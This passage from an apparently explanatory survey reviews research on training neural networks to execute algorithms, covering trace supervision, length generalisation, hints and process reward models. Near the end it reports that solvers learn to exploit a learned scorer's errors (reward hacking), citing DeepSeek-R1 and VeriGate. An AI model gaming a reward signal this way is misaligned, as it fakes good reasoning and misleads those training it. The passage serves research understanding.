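| Abbe and colleagues | Addition, shifted numbers | 4 digits | 26 digits |
| Hou and colleagues | Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits |
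| Hou and colleagues | Gradient descent | 50 points | 80 points |
| Kraus and colleagues | Parity | 30 bits | 60 bits |
| Kraus and colleagues | Reordering five objects, signposts only | 30 symbols | About 51 symbols |

The figures from Kraus and colleagues come from their three best training runs, chosen partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse. Most of the gains are about twofold. Reed and de Freitas's network had a much larger gain, but its pointers gave it only the current column as input.

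A larger pretrained model can generalise further, but with lower accuracy. In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on traces from Python programs for 18 tasks. Their format unrolls every loop, limits each step to one operation, and restates the values that operation needs just before it. They report that the model generalised to inputs 5 to 10 times as long as those in training. On the longest inputs, accuracy on eight representative tasks ranged from 62% to 93%. Restating the values made a large difference for some tasks but not others. Without it, accuracy on the longest inputs fell from 62% to 31% for a greedy algorithm, but only from 89% to 88% for a divide-and-conquer one.

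*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that large increases in length are still hard to achieve reliably. In its Sudoku experiments, the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The total length of the reasoning can then vary by orders of magnitude while each segment stays about as long as those in training. The paper acknowledges that this is much easier than handling longer segments.

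### How small errors build up

Even if the steps never get harder, a longer trace has more chances to go wrong. If each of $T$ steps is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are correct is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T \approx e^{-\varepsilon T}.$$

A model that is 99.9% accurate on each step completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 2,000 steps about 14% of the time. To complete 1,000 steps correctly 99% of the time, it can make only about one error per 100,000 steps. Hou and colleagues trained an addition model that was even more reliable. A 100-digit sum takes roughly 15,000 tokens in their format, so 98% accuracy corresponds to about one error per 750,000 tokens.

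In practice, a model's errors at different steps are not independent. In *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, Podstawski (2026) fine-tuned two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes. At each step, the model read the current state of an algorithm and chose the next action, which a separate program carried out. He measured both how often the models chose the right action from a correct state and how often they completed a whole run successfully.

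The table gives percentages for 150 new graphs. The "if independent" columns show the step accuracy raised to the power of the average number of steps, about 25.

| Algorithm | Llama: steps | If independent | Rollouts | Qwen: steps | If independent | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 97 | 97 | 97.0 | 46 | 95 |
| Depth-first search | 99.8 | 96 | 96 | 97.0 | 46 | 94 |
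| Graph colouring | 98.8 | 73 | 80 | 99.2 | 82 | 86 |
| Borůvka (cheapest network) | 92.7 | 16 | 21 | 92.9 | 17 | 25 |
| Prim (cheapest network) | 93.9 | 21 | 41 | 87.7 | 4 | 15 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 83.5 | 1 | 13 | 86.7 | 3 | 17 |

A model can get most steps right and still fail on most problems. With Borůvka's algorithm, both models chose about 93% of actions correctly but completed only a fifth to a quarter of the graphs. However, rollouts succeeded at least about as often as they would if errors were independent, and sometimes far more often. One reason is that errors cluster. In breadth-first search, Qwen averaged 0.77 errors per graph when the program corrected each one, yet it solved 95% of the graphs on its own, so a few difficult graphs must account for most of its errors. A wrong action can also be harmless if the final answer is the same.

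Podstawski likewise warns that the gap between performance on single steps and on full rollouts does not by itself show that models' earlier mistakes cause later ones. The test graphs were also no larger than the training graphs, and the separate program did all the copying and updating, which a model with a scratchpad has to do itself.

### Traces from the wrong problem

The usual explanation for these results is that each step gives the model information it needs for the next. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) challenged this explanation by training models on traces unrelated to the question.

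Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The 500,000 training mazes came with traces from A\*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising square it has found so far. Each trace lists the squares that A\* adds to its list of candidates and the squares it explores, with their estimated costs. One group of models learned from correct traces. For another group, they shuffled the traces between mazes but kept each maze's correct path as the answer.

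The table shows the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a valid path.

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson mazes | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
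| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Wilson mazes, named after the algorithm that generates them, have no loops. Models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they usually did as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes much better. The advantage on mazes with random walls remained with a different random seed and a different shuffle.

These results show that training on an algorithm's traces can improve a model's answers without the model having learned the algorithm, contrary to a common inference. They provide less evidence about whether correct steps can teach a general algorithm, for several reasons.

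The answer in this task is a path in which each move starts where the previous one ended, so even the models trained without traces had step-by-step targets. A\* traces also lack the feature that makes an addition scratchpad easy to learn. To choose the next square, the model has to find the lowest-cost square among all those it has listed but not yet explored, and that square can be almost anywhere in the trace.

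The comparison also did not test longer problems. Valmeekam and colleagues tested those separately, and only on models trained with correct traces. Accuracy fell from 68% on problems within the training range to 16% on the longest problems, so these models had not learned A\* as a general algorithm either.

Results differed for a larger pretrained model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, which Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes. They describe the outcome as largely consistent with their main findings, but irrelevant traces gave no benefit. The model solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes after training on answers alone and 98.0% after training on swapped traces. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3% with correct traces, 78.2% with answers alone and 76.6% with swapped traces.

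In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which shares some authors with the maze work, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) then tested swapped traces on longer problems. They trained small models on synthetic word problems that took up to 15 operations to solve, and a program could check every step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
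|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

The high average of the models trained on swapped traces came from short problems. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the models were close to guessing on longer problems. This suggests that a model can solve a short problem internally, whatever it writes beforehand, but needs to write relevant steps for a long one.

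Relevant steps don't have to be perfectly valid, though. Scrambling 10% of the trace text did no measurable harm, even though none of the resulting traces passed the checks. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from models trained on correct traces came with an invalid trace.

Irrelevant traces may help because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) contrasts this with the view that the steps supply useful facts and intermediate values, and reports that content matters more than length on problems like those in training. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Replacing a model's reasoning with a similar-length trace from another problem lowered the average probability of its original answer in every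 model tested, so these models were using what they had written.

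## Must the supervisor already know the algorithm?

Most of the traces in these experiments came from programs that could already solve the task. This is the basis of the main objection to trace supervision, which has three premises:

1. Trace supervision needs correct steps for every training example.
2. Producing those steps takes a procedure that works on every example, which is already an algorithm for the task.
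3. Learned systems are most valuable for tasks where nobody has an algorithm.

If all three are true, trace supervision helps least where people want it most.

The first premise slightly overstates the requirement. Scrambling 10% of the trace text did no measurable harm in the word-problem experiments of Puduppully and colleagues. The premise also applies only to trace supervision. In step scoring, a judge has to recognise good steps but doesn't have to produce them, and training on final answers alone needs no steps. The other two premises are more questionable.

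### Steps from people, answers from slow solvers

People can write out correct steps case by case without knowing a general procedure. Uesato and colleagues trained some models to imitate human-written solutions to grade-school word problems, although nobody could have listed fixed rules for solving every such problem. The people who wrote the solutions presumably followed some procedure, but they didn't have to describe it, because training uses only the steps.

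However, people can supply steps only for problems they can solve, and two people may divide the same problem into different steps. The savings in training examples also depend on the same rule producing every step, so they may be smaller with human-written solutions.

Training data can also come from an algorithm that is too slow for everyday use. In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) used Concorde, an exact solver, to solve 40 million examples of the travelling salesperson problem, which means finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. No known method is guaranteed to do this in polynomial time. Solving them took over a million core-hours, or at least 90 core-seconds per example on average.

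They trained their network on problems with up to 100 cities and tested it on problems with 101 to 200. With random distances between cities and ten attempts per problem, it found an optimal tour 99.8% of the time. A standard fast heuristic found one 38.8% of the time.

Concorde also solved the test problems, so an algorithm was already available. The result counts against the third premise, because a learned system can be worth having even when a slow algorithm exists. The network learned from finished tours, not from Concorde's steps, so the result isn't evidence about training on intermediate steps.

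Faster ways of producing labelled examples can be misleading. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved that no polynomial-time generator can produce every question in an NP-hard yes-or-no problem with its correct answer unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those where every "no" answer does. If a complete generator existed, its random choices would prove the answer to any question it produced, because anyone could rerun it with those choices and get the same question and answer. Every "no" would then have a short proof, even for the hardest problems in NP, so NP and coNP would be equal. The examples that a fast generator produces must therefore come from an easier problem.

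Yehuda and colleagues demonstrated the danger on a database problem, deciding whether the results of one query always include those of another. A theorem prover labelled a small set of query pairs. A program then generated 99 more pairs from each one by rewriting it in ways that keep the answer the same. A network trained on 15 million examples correctly labelled 94.2% of new pairs from this process. It did worse on the complete set of 537 million pairs of very short queries, where always answering "no" would score above 90%. It did worse still on a balanced set of long queries.

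Concorde avoids this limit because it doesn't run in polynomial time, which is also why the labels cost so much.

### Reasons to copy a known algorithm

A learned copy of an algorithm can be useful even when the original is fast. Suppose a network estimates travel times from traffic cameras, and a shortest-path algorithm then picks a route. A small change in one estimate usually leaves the route the same, so the gradient is zero and the network can't learn from bad routes. If a second network replaces the algorithm, gradients can pass through it, and both networks can be trained together.

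*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* gives a routing system of this kind as an example. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) add in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution* that converting raw data into the form an algorithm accepts can discard much of the relevant information.

The copy usually loses the algorithm's guarantee of a correct answer, so it is worth using only if what it gains from the raw data outweighs the lost reliability. Making this reply also means conceding the second premise, because the reply justifies using traces of known algorithms but doesn't help with tasks that nobody can solve.

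### How much a supervisor can specify

Supervision comes in degrees, which the objection overlooks. A supervisor can specify much less than a full trace, or even more. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, mention an earlier system whose users had to design and assemble low-level subroutines for each task. At the other extreme, Mahdavi and colleagues trained their own networks on questions and answers alone. In between, Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, define the possible states and moves but can let the network learn which moves are good.

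The table lists six levels, using sorting as the example.

| What the supervisor specifies | What this means for sorting | A method that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The order of the list after every step | Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete networks |
| State format | What counts as a state, which swaps are legal and what each one does | Schutz and colleagues, when training on rewards |
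| Subgoals | The order of the list at a few points along the way | Gülçehre and Bengio's targets for the shape at each location |
| Number of steps | One update per item, for example | Standard CLRS networks without hints |
| Invariances | 5, 2, 4 and 90, 10, 40 need the same rearrangement | *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* |
| Nothing beyond the answer | The sorted list | Mahdavi and colleagues |

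The methods don't match these levels exactly. Someone must still choose how many updates a network without hints performs, and Bevilacqua and colleagues' Hint-ReLIC combines full traces with invariances. Even a full trace may not be enough, since Mylonas and Spyropoulos's insertion-sort network needed one target beyond the trace.

The levels also require different kinds of knowledge. Writing a trace requires knowing an algorithm, but an invariance can be a fact about the problem. For example, someone who has never seen a sorting algorithm can still know that only the relative order of the numbers matters.

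Specifying nothing is easiest for the supervisor but, as Joshi and colleagues showed, it can make learning much harder.

### Sorting without hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argued against hints in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, before they developed their discrete networks. One of their objections is that hints take work to design. Someone has to write separate hints for every algorithm, and the network must be able to predict each hint from the previous one with a single round of messages between items. Hints that suit one network design may not suit another.

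Another is that hints push a network toward working sequentially when it could work in parallel. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on insertion sort with and without hints and ran them on lists of 64 items. After every step, they checked how many predicted pointers already matched the final output. The network without hints settled almost all its pointers in the first few steps. The hint-trained network changed its hints more gradually, somewhat like insertion sort, but did not connect them well to its final answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may treat predicting the hints as a separate task.

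Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's alternative begins with a change to the network. A network trained on hints feeds its predicted hints back into the next step, which gives it extra computation that networks trained without hints normally lack. They kept this computation but set no targets for it, so the network could use it for whatever information was helpful. They also removed each item's original position from the input where the answer doesn't depend on it. Accuracy at sorting 64 items rose to 90.7%, from between 68.5% and 81.3% depending on the number of steps.

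They then added a loss based on the invariance in the table. Any sorting method that only compares items makes the same moves on 5, 2, 4 as on 90, 10, 40. For each training list, a program generates a second list with the same relative order. Let $v_i$ be the network's vector for item $i$ of the first list at some step, and $v'_j$ its vector for item $j$ of the second. For each item, the extra loss is

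$$-\log \frac{\exp \phi(v_i, v'_i)}{\sum_j \exp \phi(v_i, v'_j)},$$

where $\phi$ is a learned measure of similarity. The loss is low when the vector for 5 is closer to the vector for 90 than to those for 10 and 40. Training applies it at every step, but nothing specifies what the vectors should contain or which items the network should compare first.

With this loss, accuracy rose to 98.7%, compared with 95.2% for the best hint-trained network, a version of Hint-ReLIC trained on heapsort. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs on inputs of size 64. For sorting, it shows a range for the hint-trained networks because each one learned a different algorithm.

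| Task | Ordinary hints | Hint-ReLIC | No hints, modified network | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 32.1–79.9 | 92.7–95.2 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| Kruskal (cheapest network) | 91.2 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 | – |
| Floyd–Warshall (all shortest paths) | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 | – |

The modified network did better than ordinary hints on 14 of 18 tasks even without the extra loss. Hint-ReLIC remained ahead on nine of the eleven graph tasks that had scores for both. So the advantage over the best use of hints was mostly limited to sorting, where a strong invariance is easy to state. For shortest paths, multiplying all distances by the same number also leaves the algorithm's decisions unchanged, but the network's built-in rescaling makes pairs of inputs that differ only in this way uninformative.

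Knowing the right number of steps mattered little for sorting. Before adding the extra loss, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried the step counts of insertion sort, bubble sort, quicksort and heapsort, and accuracy stayed between 89.7% and 91.1%.

The sorting score is also lower than a general algorithm would achieve. It is the accuracy on individual pointers, and a list of 64 items has 64 pointers. If errors were independent, about 44% of lists would be completely correct. The true share is probably higher, since one misplaced item affects several pointers.

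### When hints lower accuracy

Mahdavi and colleagues had already found that hints often reduce accuracy. They compared three standard network designs on all 30 CLRS tasks. On larger inputs, average accuracy was 51.0% with hints and 60.0% without them for the first design, 52.3% and 57.0% for the second, and 44.7% and 49.5% for the third. The first design did better without hints on 22 tasks, but the third did so on only 16.

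Mahdavi and colleagues also showed that a network trained on answers can score high on a benchmark but fail on other graphs. One of their networks scored 98% at finding bridges, the edges whose removal would split a graph into disconnected parts. But the bridges in the benchmark's graphs are mostly in chains that hang off the main body. Mahdavi and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of graphs, with two dense clusters in each graph. In the first graph of each pair, a single edge joins the clusters, so it is a bridge. The second graph has another edge between the clusters, so the original edge is no longer a bridge. The network classified the original edge correctly in both graphs for only seven pairs, while random guessing would be right for about 250.

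Yu and colleagues later tested hints with a network that stores a vector for every pair of items. Hints helped on six of the 30 tasks, hurt on eight and made little difference on seven. On the other nine, the hint-trained network ran out of memory. Without hints, the network scored 96.2% on Floyd–Warshall and 90.1% on strongly connected components. Both scores were higher than Hint-ReLIC's. These were the two tasks on which the earlier network without hints had trailed Hint-ReLIC the most.

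Hints had large effects on individual tasks, raising accuracy on depth-first search from 75.1% to 100% but lowering it on binary search from 94.5% to 24.7%. On shortest paths in graphs of 160 nodes, ten times the training size, the network scored 99.3% without hints and 75.2% with them. The comparison is uneven because predicting hints takes so much memory that the hint-trained networks had 8 layers, while the others had 32 to 80.

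The choice of algorithm may also explain part of the harm. Engelmayer and colleagues kept the hints but took them from algorithms that do many operations at once. For example, bubble sort compares one pair of neighbours at a time, while odd-even transposition sort compares half of all neighbouring pairs in one round and the other half in the next. Training on odd-even transposition sort took less than a quarter of the time needed for bubble sort. Average accuracy on larger lists was also higher for all four network designs tested, although results varied widely between random seeds. For searching a sorted list, a parallel method scored 100% with every design, while binary search scored between 3.4% and 79.8%.

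Schutz and colleagues report that on Prim's algorithm with 64 nodes, a standard hint-trained network got 2.6% of graphs entirely correct, while Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network got all of them correct. Both learned from full traces, but the discrete network could only pass its state between steps as values from a fixed set. The finding that hints lower accuracy therefore applies to networks that are free to compute their answers without following the trace.

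These comparisons show that an algorithm's trace isn't always the best thing to teach, even when the supervisor knows the algorithm. They don't show that a supervisor can do without an algorithm, because in CLRS a program supplies the answers as well as the traces.

### Optimisation problems with no good steps to copy

Hard optimisation problems are a better test of the objection. A solver can find optimal answers for small examples, but nobody knows a fast rule for reaching them, so a model has no good trace to imitate. Mahdavi and colleagues note that collecting hints for such problems may be infeasible.

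Schutz and colleagues treat the task as a series of moves and call their method GNARL. For the travelling salesperson problem, a state is a partial tour, and at each move the network only has to choose an unvisited city to add to the end. Every completed run is therefore a valid round trip, though not necessarily a short one.

The model can learn to choose by imitation. Concorde finds an optimal tour for a small example, and the model copies the order of the cities as a series of moves. Concorde used different steps to find the tour, and the moves don't explain why one city should follow another. This undermines the second premise, because a finished answer can supply a sequence of correct steps once someone has defined what a move is.

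The network can also learn by reinforcement learning, without any expert. If $J(s)$ measures the quality of state $s$, the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$R = J(s') - J(s).$$

The rewards over a whole run add up to the quality of the final solution, apart from a starting term. Each step gets a reward, but nobody judges whether the step was right, so this is closer to outcome supervision than to step scoring.

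The next table shows how much longer than optimal the tours were, in percent, after training on graphs of 20 cities. Christofides is a classical approximation algorithm.

| Method | 40 cities | 100 cities | 200 cities | 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christofides | 10.1 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Earlier neural algorithmic reasoning method | 7.5 | 23.8 | 33.6 | 38.5 |
| GNARL, imitating optimal tours | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 11.8 |
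| GNARL, rewards only | 3.0 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 45.2 |

Training on optimal tours for 20 cities was enough for GNARL to produce fairly good tours for 200. It didn't learn a general algorithm for finding the shortest tour, since the gap between its tours and the optimal ones widens as the number of cities grows. At 1,000 cities, its tours were on average about as long as those from the Christofides algorithm, and computing a single tour took about four hours on one processor core. Schutz and colleagues don't present GNARL as a rival to specialised solvers.

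Rewards worked better for minimum vertex cover, which asks for the set of nodes with the lowest total weight that touches every edge. After training on graphs of 16 nodes, the reward-only network found covers for graphs of 1,024 nodes whose total weight was 5.5% lower than that of covers from a standard approximation algorithm. Training by imitating optimal covers gave a 5.0% reduction.

An earlier network in the same comparison, PDNAR, learned from both optimal answers and the steps of that approximation algorithm. The total weight of its covers was 4.3% lower than the algorithm's, but 9.5% higher when it trained without the steps. So training on steps can help even when they come from an algorithm worse than the one people want, as long as another source of information, such as optimal answers for small examples, lets the network improve on that algorithm.

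Schutz and colleagues also tried adding edges to a graph so that it stays connected when nodes fail, a problem with no strong algorithm to imitate. A model trained on rewards alone did about as well as an earlier system built specifically for this problem. They trained another model to imitate a weak expert that greedily picks the best next edge. On one class of graphs, where the most important nodes fail first, the imitating model did very badly, while the reward-only model did better than the specialised system on larger graphs.

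Rewards were much less reliable for classical algorithms. On the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm, no network trained on rewards solved more than 40% of the validation problems, while imitation reached a correct solution on 93.6% of larger test graphs. For breadth-first search, a single reward for a correct final answer gave a perfect score with one random seed and zero with the other four. A reward based on how many nodes had the right distance from the source gave perfect scores, but it requires the correct distances, which in practice come from an algorithm. Schutz and colleagues recommend imitation whenever expert steps are available.

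GNARL still depends on knowledge of the task, because someone has to define the states, the legal moves and the effect of each move. For Bellman–Ford, the designers supplied the rule for updating a distance along one edge, and the network had to learn which edge to choose. Letting one move update every edge leaving a node would have shortened the runs, but the designers would then have supplied more of the algorithm themselves.

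## Judging steps without prescribing them

A supervisor can sometimes recognise a valid step without being able to produce the whole solution. A teacher can spot a missing carry whichever method a student uses, and a referee can find a gap in a proof they could not have written. Step scoring relies on this ability, so nobody has to supply a trace.

People can't read every solution a model writes during training, so researchers usually train a process reward model to imitate their judgements.

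### From step scores to a solution score

A process reward model is typically a language model that reads a question and a solution. After each step $t$ it outputs a probability $q_t$ that the step is correct. With step labels $y_t$ of 1 or 0, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \big[\, y_t \log q_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-q_t) \,\big].$$

Ranking whole solutions requires a single score for each. Two common choices are

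$$\prod_t q_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_t q_t.$$

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) multiply the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. If the three lines of a sum score 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95, the product is 0.28, while the alternative, the minimum, is 0.30. The product slightly penalises longer solutions, since ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82 and thirty give 0.55. The choice made little difference in their tests, where 78.2% of problems were solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

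Neither rule suits a solution that corrects its own mistake. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead estimate the probability $\alpha_t$ that a step breaks valid reasoning and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs invalid reasoning. The probability $g_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

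Suppose a missing carry lowers $g$ to 0.1, and the next line corrects it, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$. The score recovers to about 0.9, whereas a product could not rise.

A scorer can pick the best of many finished solutions, guide a search, or provide rewards for training the solver, the model that writes the solutions. Only the training changes what the solver has learned.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

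Uesato and colleagues trained a step scorer on 9,856 human labels from 1,560 solutions to grade-school word problems. The annotators could see a reference solution, so the study did not test whether people could judge steps without one. The researchers compared this scorer with an outcome scorer, which learned only to predict whether the final answer would be right.

They also used the scorers to train solvers. With the step scorer, a program sampled 96 candidates for each next step and kept the highest-scoring one. The solver then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. The table shows error rates in percent when the scorer also helped choose among 96 solutions at test time.

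| How the solver learned | Scorer used | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Step | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Rewards for final answers | Outcome | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Rewards from the outcome scorer | Outcome | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation, then the outcome scorer | Outcome | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Imitation, then the step scorer | Step | 12.9 | 3.8 |

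The final-answer error rates are similar, but the rates of faulty reasoning vary by more than a factor of three. The faulty-reasoning figures are noisy, but the solver trained directly on final answers still stands out from the others.

Surprisingly, the outcome scorer was about as useful as the step scorer. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the scorer than checking a final answer by working it out. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

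They also tested their models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. All the models got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. So the test showed no sign that judging steps had taught a more general procedure, though it covered only one unfamiliar set of problems.

### 800,000 labels and a fixed solver

Lightman and colleagues used MATH for their main comparison and collected far more labels, about 800,000 for 75,000 solutions. The labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution, which is closer to the situation described in the reply. They marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made labelling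 about 2.6 times as efficient.

Lightman and colleagues used the step labels to train only the scorer and deliberately did not train the solver further. The solver, a model based on GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each method picked one solution per problem. The step scorer picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome scorer for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. Step labels therefore produced a better judge of solutions, but the experiment didn't test whether they would also produce a better solver.

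The two scorers had also learned from different solutions, and the outcome scorer had many more of them. A smaller experiment removed this difference by using the large step scorer to label the same sets of solutions in different ways. Scorers trained on the step labels did better at every data size. Lightman and colleagues think that Uesato and colleagues found so little difference because they had few step labels.

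The researchers then tested the methods on exams published after the model's pretraining data was collected. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method picked a right answer from 100 solutions. American high-school students take the AP exams, and AMC 10 and 12 are mathematics competitions.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Outcome scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
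| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The outcome scorer did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, while the step scorer beat the vote on every exam. Some margins are small, and in calculus the step scorer beat the vote by only three questions. Lightman and colleagues conclude that the step scorer tolerates "a modest amount of distribution shift". The questions came from new sources but were not systematically longer, so they don't test length generalisation.

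The scorer also missed some subtle mistakes. In one solution, it accepted a step stating that a sequence repeats every 12 terms, when the sequence repeats every 10. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), a summary of the work, acknowledged that it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

### Labels from many continuations

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a procedure that needs only the correct final answer to each problem. A model continues the solution $N$ times from just after a given step, and a program counts how many continuations, $c$, reach that answer. The label for the step is either

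$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{or} \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0. \end{cases}$$

They labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight continuations from each step, and used the hard labels to train a scorer.

Unlike Lightman and colleagues, they also trained solvers with the step scores. Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome scorer instead gave 81.8% and 31.3%, about two percentage points lower on each. In a separate test on a 33-question Hungarian school-leaving exam, choosing solutions with a step scorer earned 9 more points out of 100 than choosing them with an outcome scorer.

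The method needs known answers and a model that can already reach them some of the time, but it doesn't need a known algorithm or people to judge the steps. Each step gets its own label, which is derived entirely from final answers.

### A promising step can be invalid

These labels measure whether a model is likely to reach the right answer from a given point, which is different from whether the step is valid. If the model recovers from an invalid step with probability $r$ in each continuation, the chance that the step receives a hard label of "correct" is

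$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

With $r = 10\%$, this is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 99.9% for 64. So more sampling can make the hard labels worse. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels matched their hand labels 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more.

The scorer can also label valid steps as incorrect. On a difficult problem, a model might reach the right answer only 2% of the time after a valid step. If the scorer samples eight continuations, all eight would fail 85% of the time, and the step would be labeled incorrect. Such a scorer discourages good steps that the current model can't reliably build on, including the beginnings of unfamiliar methods.

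Soft labels avoid the problem of extra sampling, but they still depend on the abilities of the model that writes the continuations. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that scorers trained on labels from continuations typically generalised worse than those trained on judgements by people or another language model.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) makes two assumptions under which the two ideas coincide: a solution with only correct steps always ends in the right answer, and a solution with any incorrect step always ends in a wrong one. A step is then correct exactly when it belongs to at least one successful solution. The second assumption often fails in practice. The model that wrote "there are 2 days in a day" still found the right number of face masks,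 and a model can also reach the right answer by correcting a mistake in a later step.

Labels can also come from logic. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds training examples from symbolic derivations, in which each step names the facts and the rule it uses. The label depends only on whether the step follows from what came before. This measures validity directly, but it only works for tasks that can be expressed in formal rules.

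### Why DeepSeek set step scores aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose reasoning developed largely through rewards for final answers. The company had also tried process reward models, and the paper gives three reasons for abandoning them:

- General reasoning has no obvious division into small steps.
- It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't produce enough of them.
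- Solvers inevitably learn to exploit a learned scorer's errors, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the scorer takes extra resources and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and helpful in guided search, but thought their benefits too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its failed attempts don't show that the approach can't work.

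Other work supports the third reason. Agrawal and colleagues (2026) warn in *VeriGate* that solvers trained directly against a process reward model can exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. A scorer can also become less useful as the solver improves. Before reinforcement learning, choosing answers with the *Math-Shepherd* scorer gave the right answer to 37.3% of a set of MATH problems, against 35.1% for choosing the most common answer. After the solver had trained on the scorer's scores, using the scorer gave 41.1% and choosing the most common answer gave 42.3%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the original scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the improved solver.

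### Proofs with no answer to check

Rewards for final answers have limits too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that they encourage models to guess and check, because an answer gets the same reward whether the model derived it or found it by searching. Many proofs also have no final answer to check.

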